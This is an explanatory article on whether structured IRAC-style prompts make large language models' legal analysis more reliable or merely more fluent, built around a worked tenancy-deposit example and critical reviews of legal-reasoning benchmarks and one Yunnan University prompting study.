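# Structured step-by-step prompts for legal reasoning: do they make a model's analysis more reliable or only more fluent?

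## Legal analysis in stages, and what it means for it to be reliable

Lawyers and researchers often ask large language models legal questions using a staged prompt, or template, which is a reusable set of instructions that defines the task, supplies background knowledge such as the relevant statute, and lists the reasoning steps to follow. A plain prompt contains only the question. Staged prompts take their steps from the way law schools teach students to write, and the resulting text usually looks more like a lawyer's work. Researchers have been testing whether the analysis is also more reliable since about 2022.

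An invented dispute shows how working in stages changes the written analysis. Suppose section 12 of a tenancy statute requires a landlord who keeps any part of a deposit to send the tenant a list of deductions within 30 days of the tenant moving out. A landlord who misses the deadline must repay the whole deposit, unless the tenant gave no forwarding address in writing. "Writing" includes electronic messages. Mara moves out on 1 June and texts her landlord her new address. He keeps $400 for a cracked sink and sends the list on 11 July. Must he repay the $400?

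Given the statute, the facts and the bare question, a model might reply in one sentence: yes, the landlord sent the list too late, so Mara gets her $400 back. With an added instruction to work through four headings, it might produce this:

> *Issue:* Must the landlord repay the $400 he kept?
>
> *Rule:* Under section 12, a landlord who sends the list more than 30 days after the tenant leaves must repay the whole deposit, unless the tenant gave no forwarding address in writing.
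>
> *Application:* The landlord sent the list after 40 days, so he missed the deadline. Mara gave her address by text message. Section 12 counts electronic messages as writing, so the exception does not apply.
>
> *Conclusion:* The landlord must repay the $400.

Both answers give the same verdict, but the longer one covers the exception, which the short one omits, and a reader can check each of its lines against the statute. The model might still have answered "yes" whatever it had written under the headings.

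### IRAC and the legal syllogism

The four headings form IRAC (Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion), the order of analysis that common-law schools teach. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for testing language models, illustrates it with a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its "principal place of business". Under a rule from a US Supreme Court case, that is the place from which the senior officers direct the company. The chief executive and the board are in California, so the answer is California. The rule makes the Texas sales and the Florida factory irrelevant, which is one good reason to state it before discussing the facts.

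IRAC is based on the legal syllogism, a deduction with the rule as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the legal outcome as conclusion. The textbook example is the proof that Socrates is mortal. Mary Beth Beazley, a law teacher who contributed to *The Value of IRAC*, a 1995 collection of essays in The Second Draft, gives her students an incomplete version: all human beings are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. The missing premise is that men are human beings. In Mara's case, the corresponding premise is that a text message counts as writing. If the statute had not defined "writing", the two sides would probably be arguing about that premise.

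The order also helps the reader. Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2022) tells students to repeat the key phrases of the rule when they apply it, so that the reader can see how the law fits the facts. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that the parties, the appeal courts and the public must be able to examine every step of a judicial decision, and that outcomes must be predictable and consistent. When an analysis keeps rule and application apart, an appeal court can see whether the judge got the law wrong or misapplied it.

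IRAC does not record how lawyers think. Linna and Linna use it only to present material, and note that it has no letter for establishing the facts. *Why-Rac?* (Graham, 2015) collects two decades of complaints from law teachers. They object that IRAC obscures the choice between competing rules, which is often the hardest part, and that a syllogism suggests a certainty that law seldom offers. Another complaint, especially relevant to language models, is that students tend to jump to a conclusion and then make the analysis fit, which may not show in a finished text that follows IRAC order perfectly.

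### From law school to prompt

The syllogism can be turned into a short prompt. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a Chinese criminal case and asked it to use legal syllogism, explaining that the law article is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. In their illustration, A kicks B to the ground and takes B's phone by coercion. When told only to think step by step, GPT-3 listed the kick and the taking as separate acts and concluded that A had committed theft and assault. With the syllogism prompt, it stated the law on robbery first, treated both acts as parts of one offence, and concluded that A had committed robbery. The example shows the method at its best, and the prompt didn't include the law, so the model had to recall the article.

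Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, built prompts from IRAC and similar methods for Japanese bar exam questions and included the relevant articles. Longer templates followed, including a three-part one from Yunnan University. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates between models on legal questions, still treats IRAC as the legal form of step-by-step prompting. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* uses the structure in training. A small model is first trained on a stronger model's IRAC analyses, then rewarded for following the structure. Its accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 47.9% to 58.1%, but because this gain came from training, it doesn't show what an instruction alone can do.

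All these prompts elicit a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe two common ways to get one: show the model a few solved examples with their steps, or add "Let's think step by step". Writing out steps can change the answer because a model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with limited computation for each. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$. In each cycle, the model $M$ reads the whole text so far, $S_k$, and appends one token. Only the text carries information from one cycle to the next. They compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. Once the model has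 written "40 days", it can use that figure in every later cycle.

The order of the headings therefore matters more for a model than for a lawyer. Lawyers often state the conclusion at the start as well as the end, an order called CRAC that Washington State Bar News' *C-R-A-C* (2026) explains part by part, but they have usually finished the analysis before they write the first line. If a model writes its conclusion first, with no earlier reasoning, it hasn't done any analysis yet, and whatever it writes next can only justify that conclusion.

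Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. In the method DeepSeek-R1 made popular, a simple program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Levy and colleagues note that training that scores only the final answer doesn't particularly constrain the reasoning text, so long as it helps produce that answer. Reasoning models also change what a template can add, because they may work through the deadline and the exception in Mara's case before writing the same one-sentence reply.

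### Five properties that can come apart

An answer is *correct* if its verdict is right, which here means saying that the landlord must repay. Its analysis is *sound* if every step states the law and the facts correctly and the conclusion follows from the steps. Suppose the model writes that section 12 allows only 14 days. Forty days is late under that rule too, so the verdict is correct but the analysis is unsound. If the model applied the same rule to a landlord who sent a list on day 20, its verdict would be wrong. Jiang and Yang found a milder case in which GPT-3 reached the right charge, robbery, but cited Article 266 of the Chinese criminal code instead of Article 263, which covers robbery.

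Guha and colleagues check explanations for five kinds of error: a misstated rule, misstated facts, a wrong outcome, faulty logic and bad arithmetic. They grade separately whether the explanation contains any analysis, since a text can avoid all five errors by restating the rule, the facts and the right result. In their example, Alice contracts to sell Bob her bike, and the rule is that one body of law governs sales of goods and another governs services and land. The explanation needs to say that a bike is a good. Soundness as defined above also requires that link, because the conclusion does not follow from the written text without it. Common scores do not detect when the link is missing. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about accuracy and ROUGE, a measure of how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

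An analysis is *faithful* if the reasons it states are the ones the model's answer depends on. The four-part answer about Mara is sound, but the model might have said "yes" because tenants tend to win the deposit disputes in its training text. We could test this by changing the deadline in the prompt to 60 days and running it again. The landlord would then have met the deadline, so the verdict should change to "no". If it stays at "yes", the 30-day rule probably did not produce the original verdict.

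A model can use its written steps even if they don't explain how it reached its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs all the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list of those numbers does not reveal the formula. Similarly, a chain of thought can present a valid route to an answer that the model reached a different way, and experiments have found models omitting factors that influenced their answers.

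*Consistency* means that the same legal question gets the same answer when the wording, the order, the grouping of questions or the run changes. "Must the landlord repay the $400?" and "May the landlord keep the $400?" are the same question in law. A model could answer one as above and the other with an equally polished analysis concluding that Mara gave no written address because she "only sent a text". Small changes in wording do affect results. Yu and colleagues tried three versions of a plain prompt on 81 bar exam questions. Adding the word "following" raised accuracy from 0.7160 to 0.7407, and replacing "the given premise" with a reference to the Japanese civil code lowered it to 0.7037. The highest and lowest scores differ by three questions, though more answers may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Consistency also doesn't guarantee the other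 properties, since a model can make the same mistake every time, such as reading 14 days into section 12.

*Fluency* is how well organised, complete and professional the text appears, whether or not it is sound. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (Kang, Qu and colleagues, 2023), law students graded ChatGPT's analyses of 40 scenarios from Malaysian contract law and Australian rules on dependent children. The graders agreed that 37 were fluent, that the reasoning was correct and consistent in two, and that the references to statutes and cases were correct and complete in one. Models have improved enormously since, so the low scores are out of date, but the gap between the scores still matters because a reader who judged by fluency would have accepted nearly all the analyses. Better models do not remove that danger. Wang and colleagues warn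 that the structured, persuasive text of reasoning models can make errors harder to notice.

### Checking the elements or filling the headings

A template may help because it makes the model check elements it would otherwise skip. The short answer to Mara's question went straight from the late list to repayment. If she had never sent an address, skipping those steps would have led to the wrong verdict, and an instruction to go through the exceptions could have prevented the mistake. An experiment by Kang and colleagues partly supports this. They added the law students' reasoning steps to ChatGPT's prompt, a portion at a time, and the F1 score of its final answers (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 0.10 with no steps to 0.89 with all of them. Correct steps in the prompt can evidently lead a model to the correct answer, but humans wrote those steps, and a complete set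 leaves the model little to decide.

Law teachers have long made the same case for students. Mary Garvey Algero, in The Second Draft, asks students to point to each part of IRAC in their drafts. When they cannot find a part or explain its absence, the analysis is often incomplete. Andrew Turner of the University of Wisconsin Law School goes further and argues that rigid IRAC counteracts habits of mind that are bad for legal practice.

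The rival hypothesis is that a template mainly leads the model to fill in the expected headings. Under "Application", for example, a model can write that the landlord failed to comply with section 12 and that no exception applies, which sounds like analysis but would fit almost any deposit dispute. Jane Kent Gionfriddo reports that her students did something similar, pushing their ideas into the "pigeon holes" of the formula without understanding how to arrive at the analysis.

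The two hypotheses predict different results in tests that researchers can actually run:

| Test | If the template makes the model check more | If it mainly fills headings |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a plain prompt | More correct verdicts, chiefly where an exception or an easily missed element decides the case | Higher ratings for the text, much the same verdicts |
| Remove one step from the template (an ablation) | Errors return on the element that the step covered | Verdicts hardly move |
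| Change the supplied law | The verdict changes where the new law requires it | The verdict often stays, with an analysis to match |
| Reword the question | The findings on each element stay the same | Verdicts vary as much as before, each with a tidy analysis |

Staged prompts could make analysis more reliable for some models or kinds of question and only more fluent for others. A model that already checks every exception has little to gain from a reminder, while one that has never learned the relevant law may have to guess what to write under "Rule". A rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that the steps helped, because many staged prompts also supply the law. If a model gets Mara's case right only after section 12 is added to the prompt, the improvement may be due entirely to having that section's text.

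## A three-stage template for legal disputes, tested on 100 questions

In July 2025, a team at Yunnan University published a three-part template for legal disputes, covering the task, background and reasoning. Software fills in each part to suit the question, scores the model's answer, and sends weak answers back for another attempt. The team tested the whole system on 100 legal questions with two models. Both improved on every measure, and legal experts rated the new answers higher. But the system also gave the models better legal material, so the results don't show how much the template itself contributed.

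### How the system builds a prompt

Suppose Mara asks the system whether her landlord must repay the $400. To work out what kind of legal task this is, the system first matches her question against the features of its task templates, giving more weight to features that contain legal terms. If she writes that the landlord kept her deposit and she is very upset, "deposit" should count for more than "upset". The weighting follows BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents.

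Next, the system looks for legal concepts to put in the background part. It stores them in a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are concepts and the links are relations between them. The graph has three layers, which run from abstract legal categories down to individual cases. To decide which concepts matter for a question $Q$, the system gives each concept $C$ a relevance score:

$$R(C,Q)=\alpha R_{text}(C,Q)+\beta R_{kg}(C,Q)+\gamma R_{case}(C,Q)+\delta R_{jur}(C,Q)$$

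The score is a weighted sum of four numbers. $R_{text}$ measures how well the words of the question match the concept's entry. $R_{kg}$ depends on how many links separate the concept from those in the question, and $R_{case}$ depends on how often relevant precedents cite the concept. $R_{jur}$ measures the overlap in jurisdiction by dividing what the question and the concept share by everything that either covers. The weights add up to 1, and the team tuned them on past queries.

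The text score is the part that comes from BM25:

$$R_{text}(C,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap C} IDF(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,C)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,C)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|C|}{avgdl}\right)}$$

The sum covers every word $t$ that appears in both the question and the entry. $IDF(t)$ is larger for rarer words, so a match on "forfeiture" adds more to the score than a match on "tenant". $f(t,C)$ is the number of times the word appears in the entry, $|C|$ is the entry's length and $avgdl$ is the average entry length. The constant $b$ sets how strongly length affects the score, and $k_1$ limits how much repeated appearances add. With $k_1$ at 1.2, a common setting, and an entry of average length, the fraction is 1.0 for one appearance, about 1.4 for two and only about 2.0 for ten. The team's version also adds a small constant to avoid penalising long entries too heavily.

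The system has four further ways to search the graph. It looks for statute numbers. It represents the question and each concept as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and compares the two. It follows links from the concepts in the question, with a discount for every extra step. It also matches professional vocabulary, and weights each term by how much more common it is in legal writing than elsewhere:

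$$w(t)=J(t)\cdot\log\frac{p_{legal}(t)+\sigma}{p_{general}(t)+\sigma}$$

Here $p_{legal}$ and $p_{general}$ are the term's frequencies in the two kinds of writing, $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and $J$ reflects how widely the term applies. A word that is equally common in both kinds of writing scores log 1, which is zero. "Estoppel" would score highly, while "consideration", which in contract law means what each side gives in return for the other's promise, would score lower because people often use the word in other senses. The system combines the four results and adds web searches to keep its legal information up to date.

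These components all select the law supplied to the model, and a lawyer who types three headings into a chatbot gets none of them. The paper's text also doesn't include a full prompt, so nobody can copy the template or see its exact reasoning instructions.

The team describes the reasoning part mostly through the standards an answer must meet. The system scores each draft on legal accuracy, coverage of the required points, citations, logical rigour and professional expression. Experts set the weights of these criteria by the Delphi method, in which they give estimates independently, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. If a draft scores below a threshold, the system changes the prompt, adds more knowledge from the graph and asks the model again, repeating this until the answer passes.

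The loop could make Mara's answer more reliable. If the first draft left out the exception for tenants who gave no written address, it should score poorly on coverage, and the next prompt could include a question about the address. But some of the standards also reward fluency. A draft can gain points for professional expression without any change to its legal analysis. The score for logical rigour measures how well each step fits the one before it, so an analysis that consistently applied a 14-day deadline, instead of the 30 days in section 12, would still score well.

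### The test and the size of the gains

The team drew its 100 question-and-answer pairs at random from COLIEE, a legal question-answering dataset, and from well-known cases in several countries. The questions cover intellectual property, contracts, torts and other areas. The two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models. Each has about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards.

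Each model answered in three configurations. The baseline was the original model with no added legal knowledge. The "traditional" configuration added a basic legal knowledge graph and a simple way to search it. The complete configuration used the three-stage prompt and the richer graph.

Three senior legal experts marked which issues were relevant to each question. *Sensitivity* is the share of relevant issues that the model identified, *specificity* is the share of irrelevant issues that it correctly left out, and *precision* is the share of the issues it identified that were relevant. Five experts separately scored citations, reasoning and conclusions from 0 to 1. The team also compared the wording of each answer with a reference answer, using two measures, BLEU and ROUGE.

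| Measure | QwQ baseline | QwQ traditional | QwQ complete | DeepSeek baseline | DeepSeek traditional | DeepSeek complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Conclusion | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Specificity | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
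| Precision | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| BLEU-1 (wording) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 (wording) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The team's summary gives the gains as percentages of the baseline, which makes them look larger. Citation accuracy "increased by 39.7%" for DeepSeek, from 0.58 to 0.81, which is 23 points on a 100-point scale. QwQ's 29.5% increase is 18 points. Sensitivity rose by about 11%, or 7 points, for both models. DeepSeek missed 38% of the relevant issues at baseline and 31% with the template. That would be useful if the gain proved reliable, but a lawyer would still have to look for the nearly one-third of issues it missed.

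### How much could be chance?

The team gives no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them. Suppose that each of the 100 pairs counts once, as right or wrong. A score near 0.65 then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/100}$, or about 5 points. This is roughly how far the score would typically move if the team drew another 100 questions of the same kind. For the difference between two separate scores, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula:

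$$SE_{unpaired}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

The standard error here is about 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true effect behind DeepSeek's 7-point gain in sensitivity could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 20. The evidence for the citation gains is stronger. On the same assumption, the interval runs from about 11 to 35 points for DeepSeek and from about 6 to 30 for QwQ.

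This estimate is probably too cautious, because all the configurations answered the same questions. Questions that are hard for the baseline are usually hard for the complete system too, and comparing the two answers to each question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. The standard error then depends on how much the differences vary between questions. In a 164-question test analyzed in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 4, and the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to 8.

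How many answers changed in each direction can determine whether a 7-point gain is distinguishable from chance. If the complete system corrected ten of the baseline's answers and spoiled three, the paired standard error would be about 3.5 points and the confidence interval would lie just above zero. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 13, the gain would still be 7 points, but the standard error would be 5.7 points and the interval would extend below zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors for this reason. The Yunnan team reports only averages, so we can't tell which case applies.

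The sensitivity scores also suggest that the team didn't count each pair once. DeepSeek's baseline score is 0.6201 to four decimal places, but with 100 or fewer questions, the closest possible scores are 0.6200 and 0.6203. The experts probably marked several issues per question. That provides more data, but less than the number of issues implies, because a model that misunderstands a question will tend to get several of its issues wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* uses a clustered standard error for related items.

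Both models improved on every measure, which makes pure luck less likely. This is weaker evidence than two independent experiments would give, because an unusually favourable set of 100 questions would have helped both models.

### Why BLEU and ROUGE reward wording

BLEU and ROUGE count the words, or short runs of words, that an answer shares with a reference. BLEU mainly measures how much of the answer appears in the reference, with a penalty for very short answers. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. The number after the name is the length of the run, so BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 compare single words.

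Both measures score word overlap with the reference answer, not legal correctness. If the reference for Mara's case is "The landlord must repay the $400," then "The landlord must not repay the $400" is the wrong verdict. It still gets a BLEU-1 score of 0.86, because six of its seven words are in the reference, and a ROUGE-1 recall of 1, because it contains all six words of the reference. "Yes, Mara gets her money back" is correct but scores zero on both. A template can raise these scores by making a model write more like the lawyers who wrote the references.

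In the Yunnan results, the two measures had little to do with the experts' opinions. Between the baseline and the complete system, DeepSeek's ROUGE-1 score rose only from 0.2779 to 0.2781, while its score for conclusions rose by 18 points. QwQ's ROUGE-1 score rose by 9 points and its score for conclusions by 16. The team takes QwQ's closer match with the reference answers as a sign of deeper legal reasoning, but it could also come from more familiar phrasing.

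Evidence from other legal tasks is mixed. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), BLEU and ROUGE scores for answers about contracts had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with lawyers' ratings of correctness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write the decisions that US patent examiners send to applicants. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, had a rank correlation of 0.03 with whether the model reached the right decision.

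German exam answers are an exception. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU and ROUGE correlated at 0.58 and 0.69 with the scores of a model judge (a language model used for grading). METEOR, a related measure of wording, correlated at about 0.72 with the grades of human reviewers who didn't know who or what had written each answer. The team attributes this to the strict order of analysis that German law students learn, which leads good answers to share many phrases and citations with the reference answer. Wording can therefore be a reasonable clue to quality in such exams, but it is a poor way to test a template, because the template may change the wording without changing the analysis.

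### The template and the knowledge graph changed together

The main flaw in the Yunnan experiment is that the complete configuration added the three-stage prompt and the richer knowledge graph at the same time. If Mara's answer improved, the prompt might have made the model check the exception, or the graph might have given it the text of section 12. The revision loop could also have caused the improvement, since a model that can retry until its answer passes has an advantage over one that answers once. The team doesn't report how many attempts the complete system made.

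The citation scores are the most likely to reflect the supplied law. In Jiang and Yang's study, GPT-3 cited the wrong article on robbery from memory, whereas a model with the right article in its prompt only has to copy the number. The traditional configuration supports this explanation, because it had no three-stage template but still achieved 13 of DeepSeek's 23 points of improvement in citations and 8 of QwQ's 18. A basic knowledge graph and a simple search were therefore enough for about half of the biggest gain in the experiment.

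The other half could come from the template, the better search or both. To find out, the team would have had to run an ablation that tested the template and the graph separately. Later experiments that vary only the supplied law give some idea of how much it affects results by itself.

### Better citations, weaker conclusions

The traditional configuration improved the models' citations but made their reasoning and conclusions worse. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.64 to 0.59 for reasoning and from 0.66 to 0.57 for conclusions. QwQ's scores fell by 6 and 8 points, and both models identified fewer of the relevant issues. According to the team, the experts found these answers "superficially professional, substantively shallow".

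In Mara's case, such an answer could quote section 12 correctly and add two more sections on deposits and a leading case without addressing whether a text message counts as writing. Its citations would all be real and relevant, and a reader who checked only those would trust it more than the plain answer.

The Yunnan team blames "single prompts", which it says push the model to pile up legal knowledge without guiding it through the reasoning. On that reading, the complete configuration did better because its template included instructions for using the material. This may be right, but the setup section defines the traditional configuration by its basic graph and simple search. A poor search could explain the decline equally well, since irrelevant passages can distract a model from the facts. The richer graph would then have solved the problem by finding better passages, regardless of the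 template.

Chance could also explain some of the declines, since a drop of 5 to 9 points is about one standard error on the rough estimate above. But the drop appears in both models and in several kinds of score, so it is still worth taking seriously.

*PatRe* reports a similar result in patent examination. Wang and colleagues gave models the earlier patents and documents that the real examiner had considered. They measured the share of each model's cited statutes that also appeared in the examiner's decision, and whether the model's decision matched the examiner's. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the share of matching statutes rose from 46.6% to 56.3%, but the share of matching decisions fell from 50.0% to 46.4%. Statute scores rose for all ten models tested, but decision scores rose for only five. The comparison is inexact because the added material was technical evidence, not law. In both experiments,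 however, better citations did not reliably come with better results.

### The hot coffee case

The team illustrates its three configurations with *Liebeck v. McDonald's Restaurants*. In 1992, 79-year-old Stella Liebeck spilled McDonald's coffee in her lap and suffered third-degree burns. Two years later, a New Mexico jury valued her losses at $200,000 and found her 20% responsible, which left $160,000 in compensatory damages. It also awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages, based on her lawyer's suggestion of two days of the company's coffee revenue, at about $1.35 million a day. The judge cut the punitive damages to $480,000, three times the compensatory amount, and the parties settled before an appeals court ruled.

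The models had to explain how the jury determined the damages and how the judge later modified the ruling. The baseline answer gives the main amounts but leaves out Liebeck's 20% share of the responsibility. The traditional answer includes that share, the two days of coffee sales and the final total of $640,000, but it wrongly describes the total as about three times the compensatory damages. The total is four times the compensatory damages of $160,000, and the punitive damages alone are three times that amount.

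The complete answer is the longest. It explains the 20% reduction as comparative negligence, the rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault. It mentions more than 700 earlier complaints, the temperature of the coffee and the settlement. It also states that the judge was "maintaining a 1:1 ratio with compensatory damages" when cutting the punitive award to $480,000.

The 1:1 ratio is wrong. Dividing $480,000 by $160,000 gives 3:1, and using the $200,000 from before the reduction still gives 2.4:1. The judge also could not have "maintained" a 1:1 ratio, because the jury's punitive award was about 17 times the compensatory damages. The answer contains both figures needed to spot the mistake.

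The expert note printed with the answers nevertheless lists the judge's "1:1 ratio reasoning" as one of the complete answer's strengths. The Yunnan team repeats the point in its discussion and calls the ratio a "principle" with a legal basis. The invented explanation made the answer seem deeper to the people responsible for checking it.

The complete answer also omits the two days of coffee revenue, even though the question asks how the jury arrived at its figures. The traditional answer, which the experts rank below it in their note, is better on this point. The complete answer is a single paragraph that mostly recounts what happened, although the team writes that it closely resembles IRAC. It names comparative negligence, but the closest it comes to a rule about reducing punitive damages is the false ratio.

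This example shows that an answer from the complete system can contain a basic error and that an expert can praise the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar problem. Models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears procurement disputes. The judgments looked correct and polished at first, even to the jury, but all the models scored zero for their use of legal provisions.

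One example can't show how often such errors occur, or that the complete system makes more of them than the baseline. A longer answer can contain more errors, and the baseline avoided a false ratio partly because it explained nothing. *Liebeck* is also an odd test of legal analysis. The case is so famous that it probably appears many times in a model's training data, and the question is about what a court did rather than what a court should do. Unlike Mara's question, it doesn't require the model to apply a rule to new facts.

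Graders might have caught the mistake with a different method. Enguehard and colleagues split an answer into separate assertions and ask lawyers to mark each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. On 150 contract questions, agreement between lawyers about correctness was 88% with this method, compared with 77% with an overall rating. A grader who had to mark "the judge maintained a 1:1 ratio" separately would be more likely to do the division.

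### Ten experts and thirty disputes

The team's best evidence is a larger review by ten legal experts, including law professors, senior judges and practising lawyers. They rated answers to 30 disputes on a scale of 1 to 5 for information quality, understanding and reasoning, expression, safety, and trust. The complete system had the highest average on all five criteria with both models. For understanding and reasoning, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.3 to 3.8 and QwQ's from 4.0 to 4.4.

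These ratings deserve some weight. Legal experts often disagree about the same answer. When three reviewers graded the same German solutions for Nagl and colleagues, the highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. Averaging ten opinions should remove much of that variation. The mistake in the *Liebeck* note also doesn't make 30 other reviews worthless.

The experts rated the traditional configuration lower than the baseline on all five questions, even though its citations were better. DeepSeek's score for understanding and reasoning fell to 2.9, and its trust score fell from 3.5 to 3.0. If the experts had simply rewarded answers that looked more legal, those scores should have risen. This is a good argument that the complete answers contained something more valuable than extra citations.

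It's harder to tell what improved, because all five ratings rose by similar amounts. Between the baseline and the complete system, each of DeepSeek's averages rose by 0.4 or 0.5 points and each of QwQ's by 0.3 to 0.5. The answers may have improved equally in every respect. Or the experts may have formed a general impression of each answer and let it influence all five scores, in which case a more fluent answer would also get a higher score for reasoning. Scores for style and substance can differ a great deal when a judge separates them. In *PatRe*, a model judge gave GPT-5-mini's unaided patent decisions 8.2 out of 10 for style and 2.5 for soundness.

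The Yunnan team doesn't report whether the experts knew which configuration had produced each answer. The printed note on *Liebeck* mentions the "Complete Version", although the team may have added the labels afterwards. In *CaseGen* (2025), a test of Chinese legal documents, the experts did not know which model had written each text and saw the texts in random order. These precautions would have helped here, although experts could probably still have recognised the complete system's answers because they were longer.

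These doubts matter less to a law firm that could install the whole system. It would care whether the answers were better, and the ratings give it some reason to run its own trial. Someone who wants to use only the three-stage prompt has much less evidence, because the team never tested the prompt without the graph.

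## Templates that split a legal rule into elements

Other researchers have run simpler experiments than the Yunnan team's, changing little except the instructions. Some of their templates only name the stages of an analysis, as IRAC does. Other templates split the legal rule into its *elements*, the separate conditions that decide whether it applies, and state how those conditions combine.

In Mara's case, the landlord must repay the $400 if he sent the list late and she gave him her address in writing. A model could judge both elements correctly and still reach the wrong verdict by combining them incorrectly, for example by ordering repayment to a tenant who never gave an address because the list was late.

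### Prompts that only name the stages

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, reported large gains from prompts based on IRAC and similar schemes. They raised the best scores on two sets of Japanese bar exam questions from 70.4% to 81.5% and from 67.9% to 74.3%. But the earlier records belonged to competition entries, most of which used older and smaller models. GPT-3 scored up to 74.1% on the first set with a plain prompt, so part of the improvement on that set came from the model.

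The fuller version that Yu and colleagues published in 2023 compares nine schemes on a newer model, GPT-3.5. The prompt for each scheme told the model to follow "the given legal reasoning approach" and then listed the stages, such as "Issue, rule, application, conclusion". On the 81 questions from 2021, the model got 58 right with the plain prompt, 59 with "Let's think step by step" and 61 with IRAC. It did best with TREACC (topic, rule, explanation, analysis, counterarguments, conclusion), getting 65 right. Six other schemes matched IRAC's score of 61.

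TREACC did not keep its lead on the 109 questions from 2022. It scored 71.6% and IRAC scored 70.6%, while "Let's think step by step" scored 75.2%, higher than all nine legal schemes. A prompt with solved questions from earlier exams did best, at 78.9%. If nine schemes are tested on 81 questions, one will probably finish a few questions ahead by luck.

Yu and colleagues illustrate IRAC with an answer that contradicts itself. The question concerns set-off, which means cancelling one debt against another. Someone who owes compensation for injuring a person may not cancel it against money that the injured person owes them. Asked whether a statement of this rule was true, GPT-3.5 answered "False", then correctly explained that the person who caused the injury may not use set-off. It also put the verdict first and used none of the four headings, so naming the stages did not make the model follow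 them.

Jiang and Yang tested their syllogism prompt on 800 real criminal cases, 100 for each of eight charges. GPT-3 named the right charge in 68.5% of cases with the syllogism prompt, 64.5% with a plain prompt and 58.75% with a prompt to think step by step. The gain over the plain prompt is 4 points, or 32 cases. Its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 9 points, by the same rough calculation as for the Yunnan results.

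Some of the step-by-step errors show how stating the law first can help. In one theft case, GPT-3 listed three facts: a man took a phone, he surrendered to the police, and the victim forgave him. It then concluded that he was guilty of "theft and surrender". When it began with the definition of theft, it left out the surrender, which is not part of that definition.

However, a syllogism can still lead to the wrong charge if the model misstates the law. In a negligence case, GPT-3 wrote as its major premise that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and the wrong charge followed logically. Jiang and Yang had also chosen charges on which the plain prompt already did fairly well. Across the whole test set, GPT-3 scored only about 30%, mostly because it didn't know the official names of the charges. For instance, it wrote "drunk driving" where Chinese law has the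 broader crime of dangerous driving.

### Right outcomes with wrong explanations

These experiments scored only the verdict, but LegalBench can also be used to score the explanation. Guha and colleagues assembled its tasks from 36 sources and sorted them by the type of legal reasoning they require. Legal professionals designed many of the tasks. For tasks about applying a rule, the prompt supplies the rule and the facts. One score records whether the model reaches the right outcome, and a person with legal training grades the explanation against an answer guide.

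GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0% on outcomes, but only 58.5% of its explanations were free of errors and 44.2% contained real analysis. GPT-4 scored 89.9%, 82.2% and 79.7% on the same three measures. The comparison between outcomes and explanations is approximate, because the explanations came from a separate prompt and the grader read only a sample of them for some tasks. Still, a study that measures only outcomes could easily miss much unsound reasoning.

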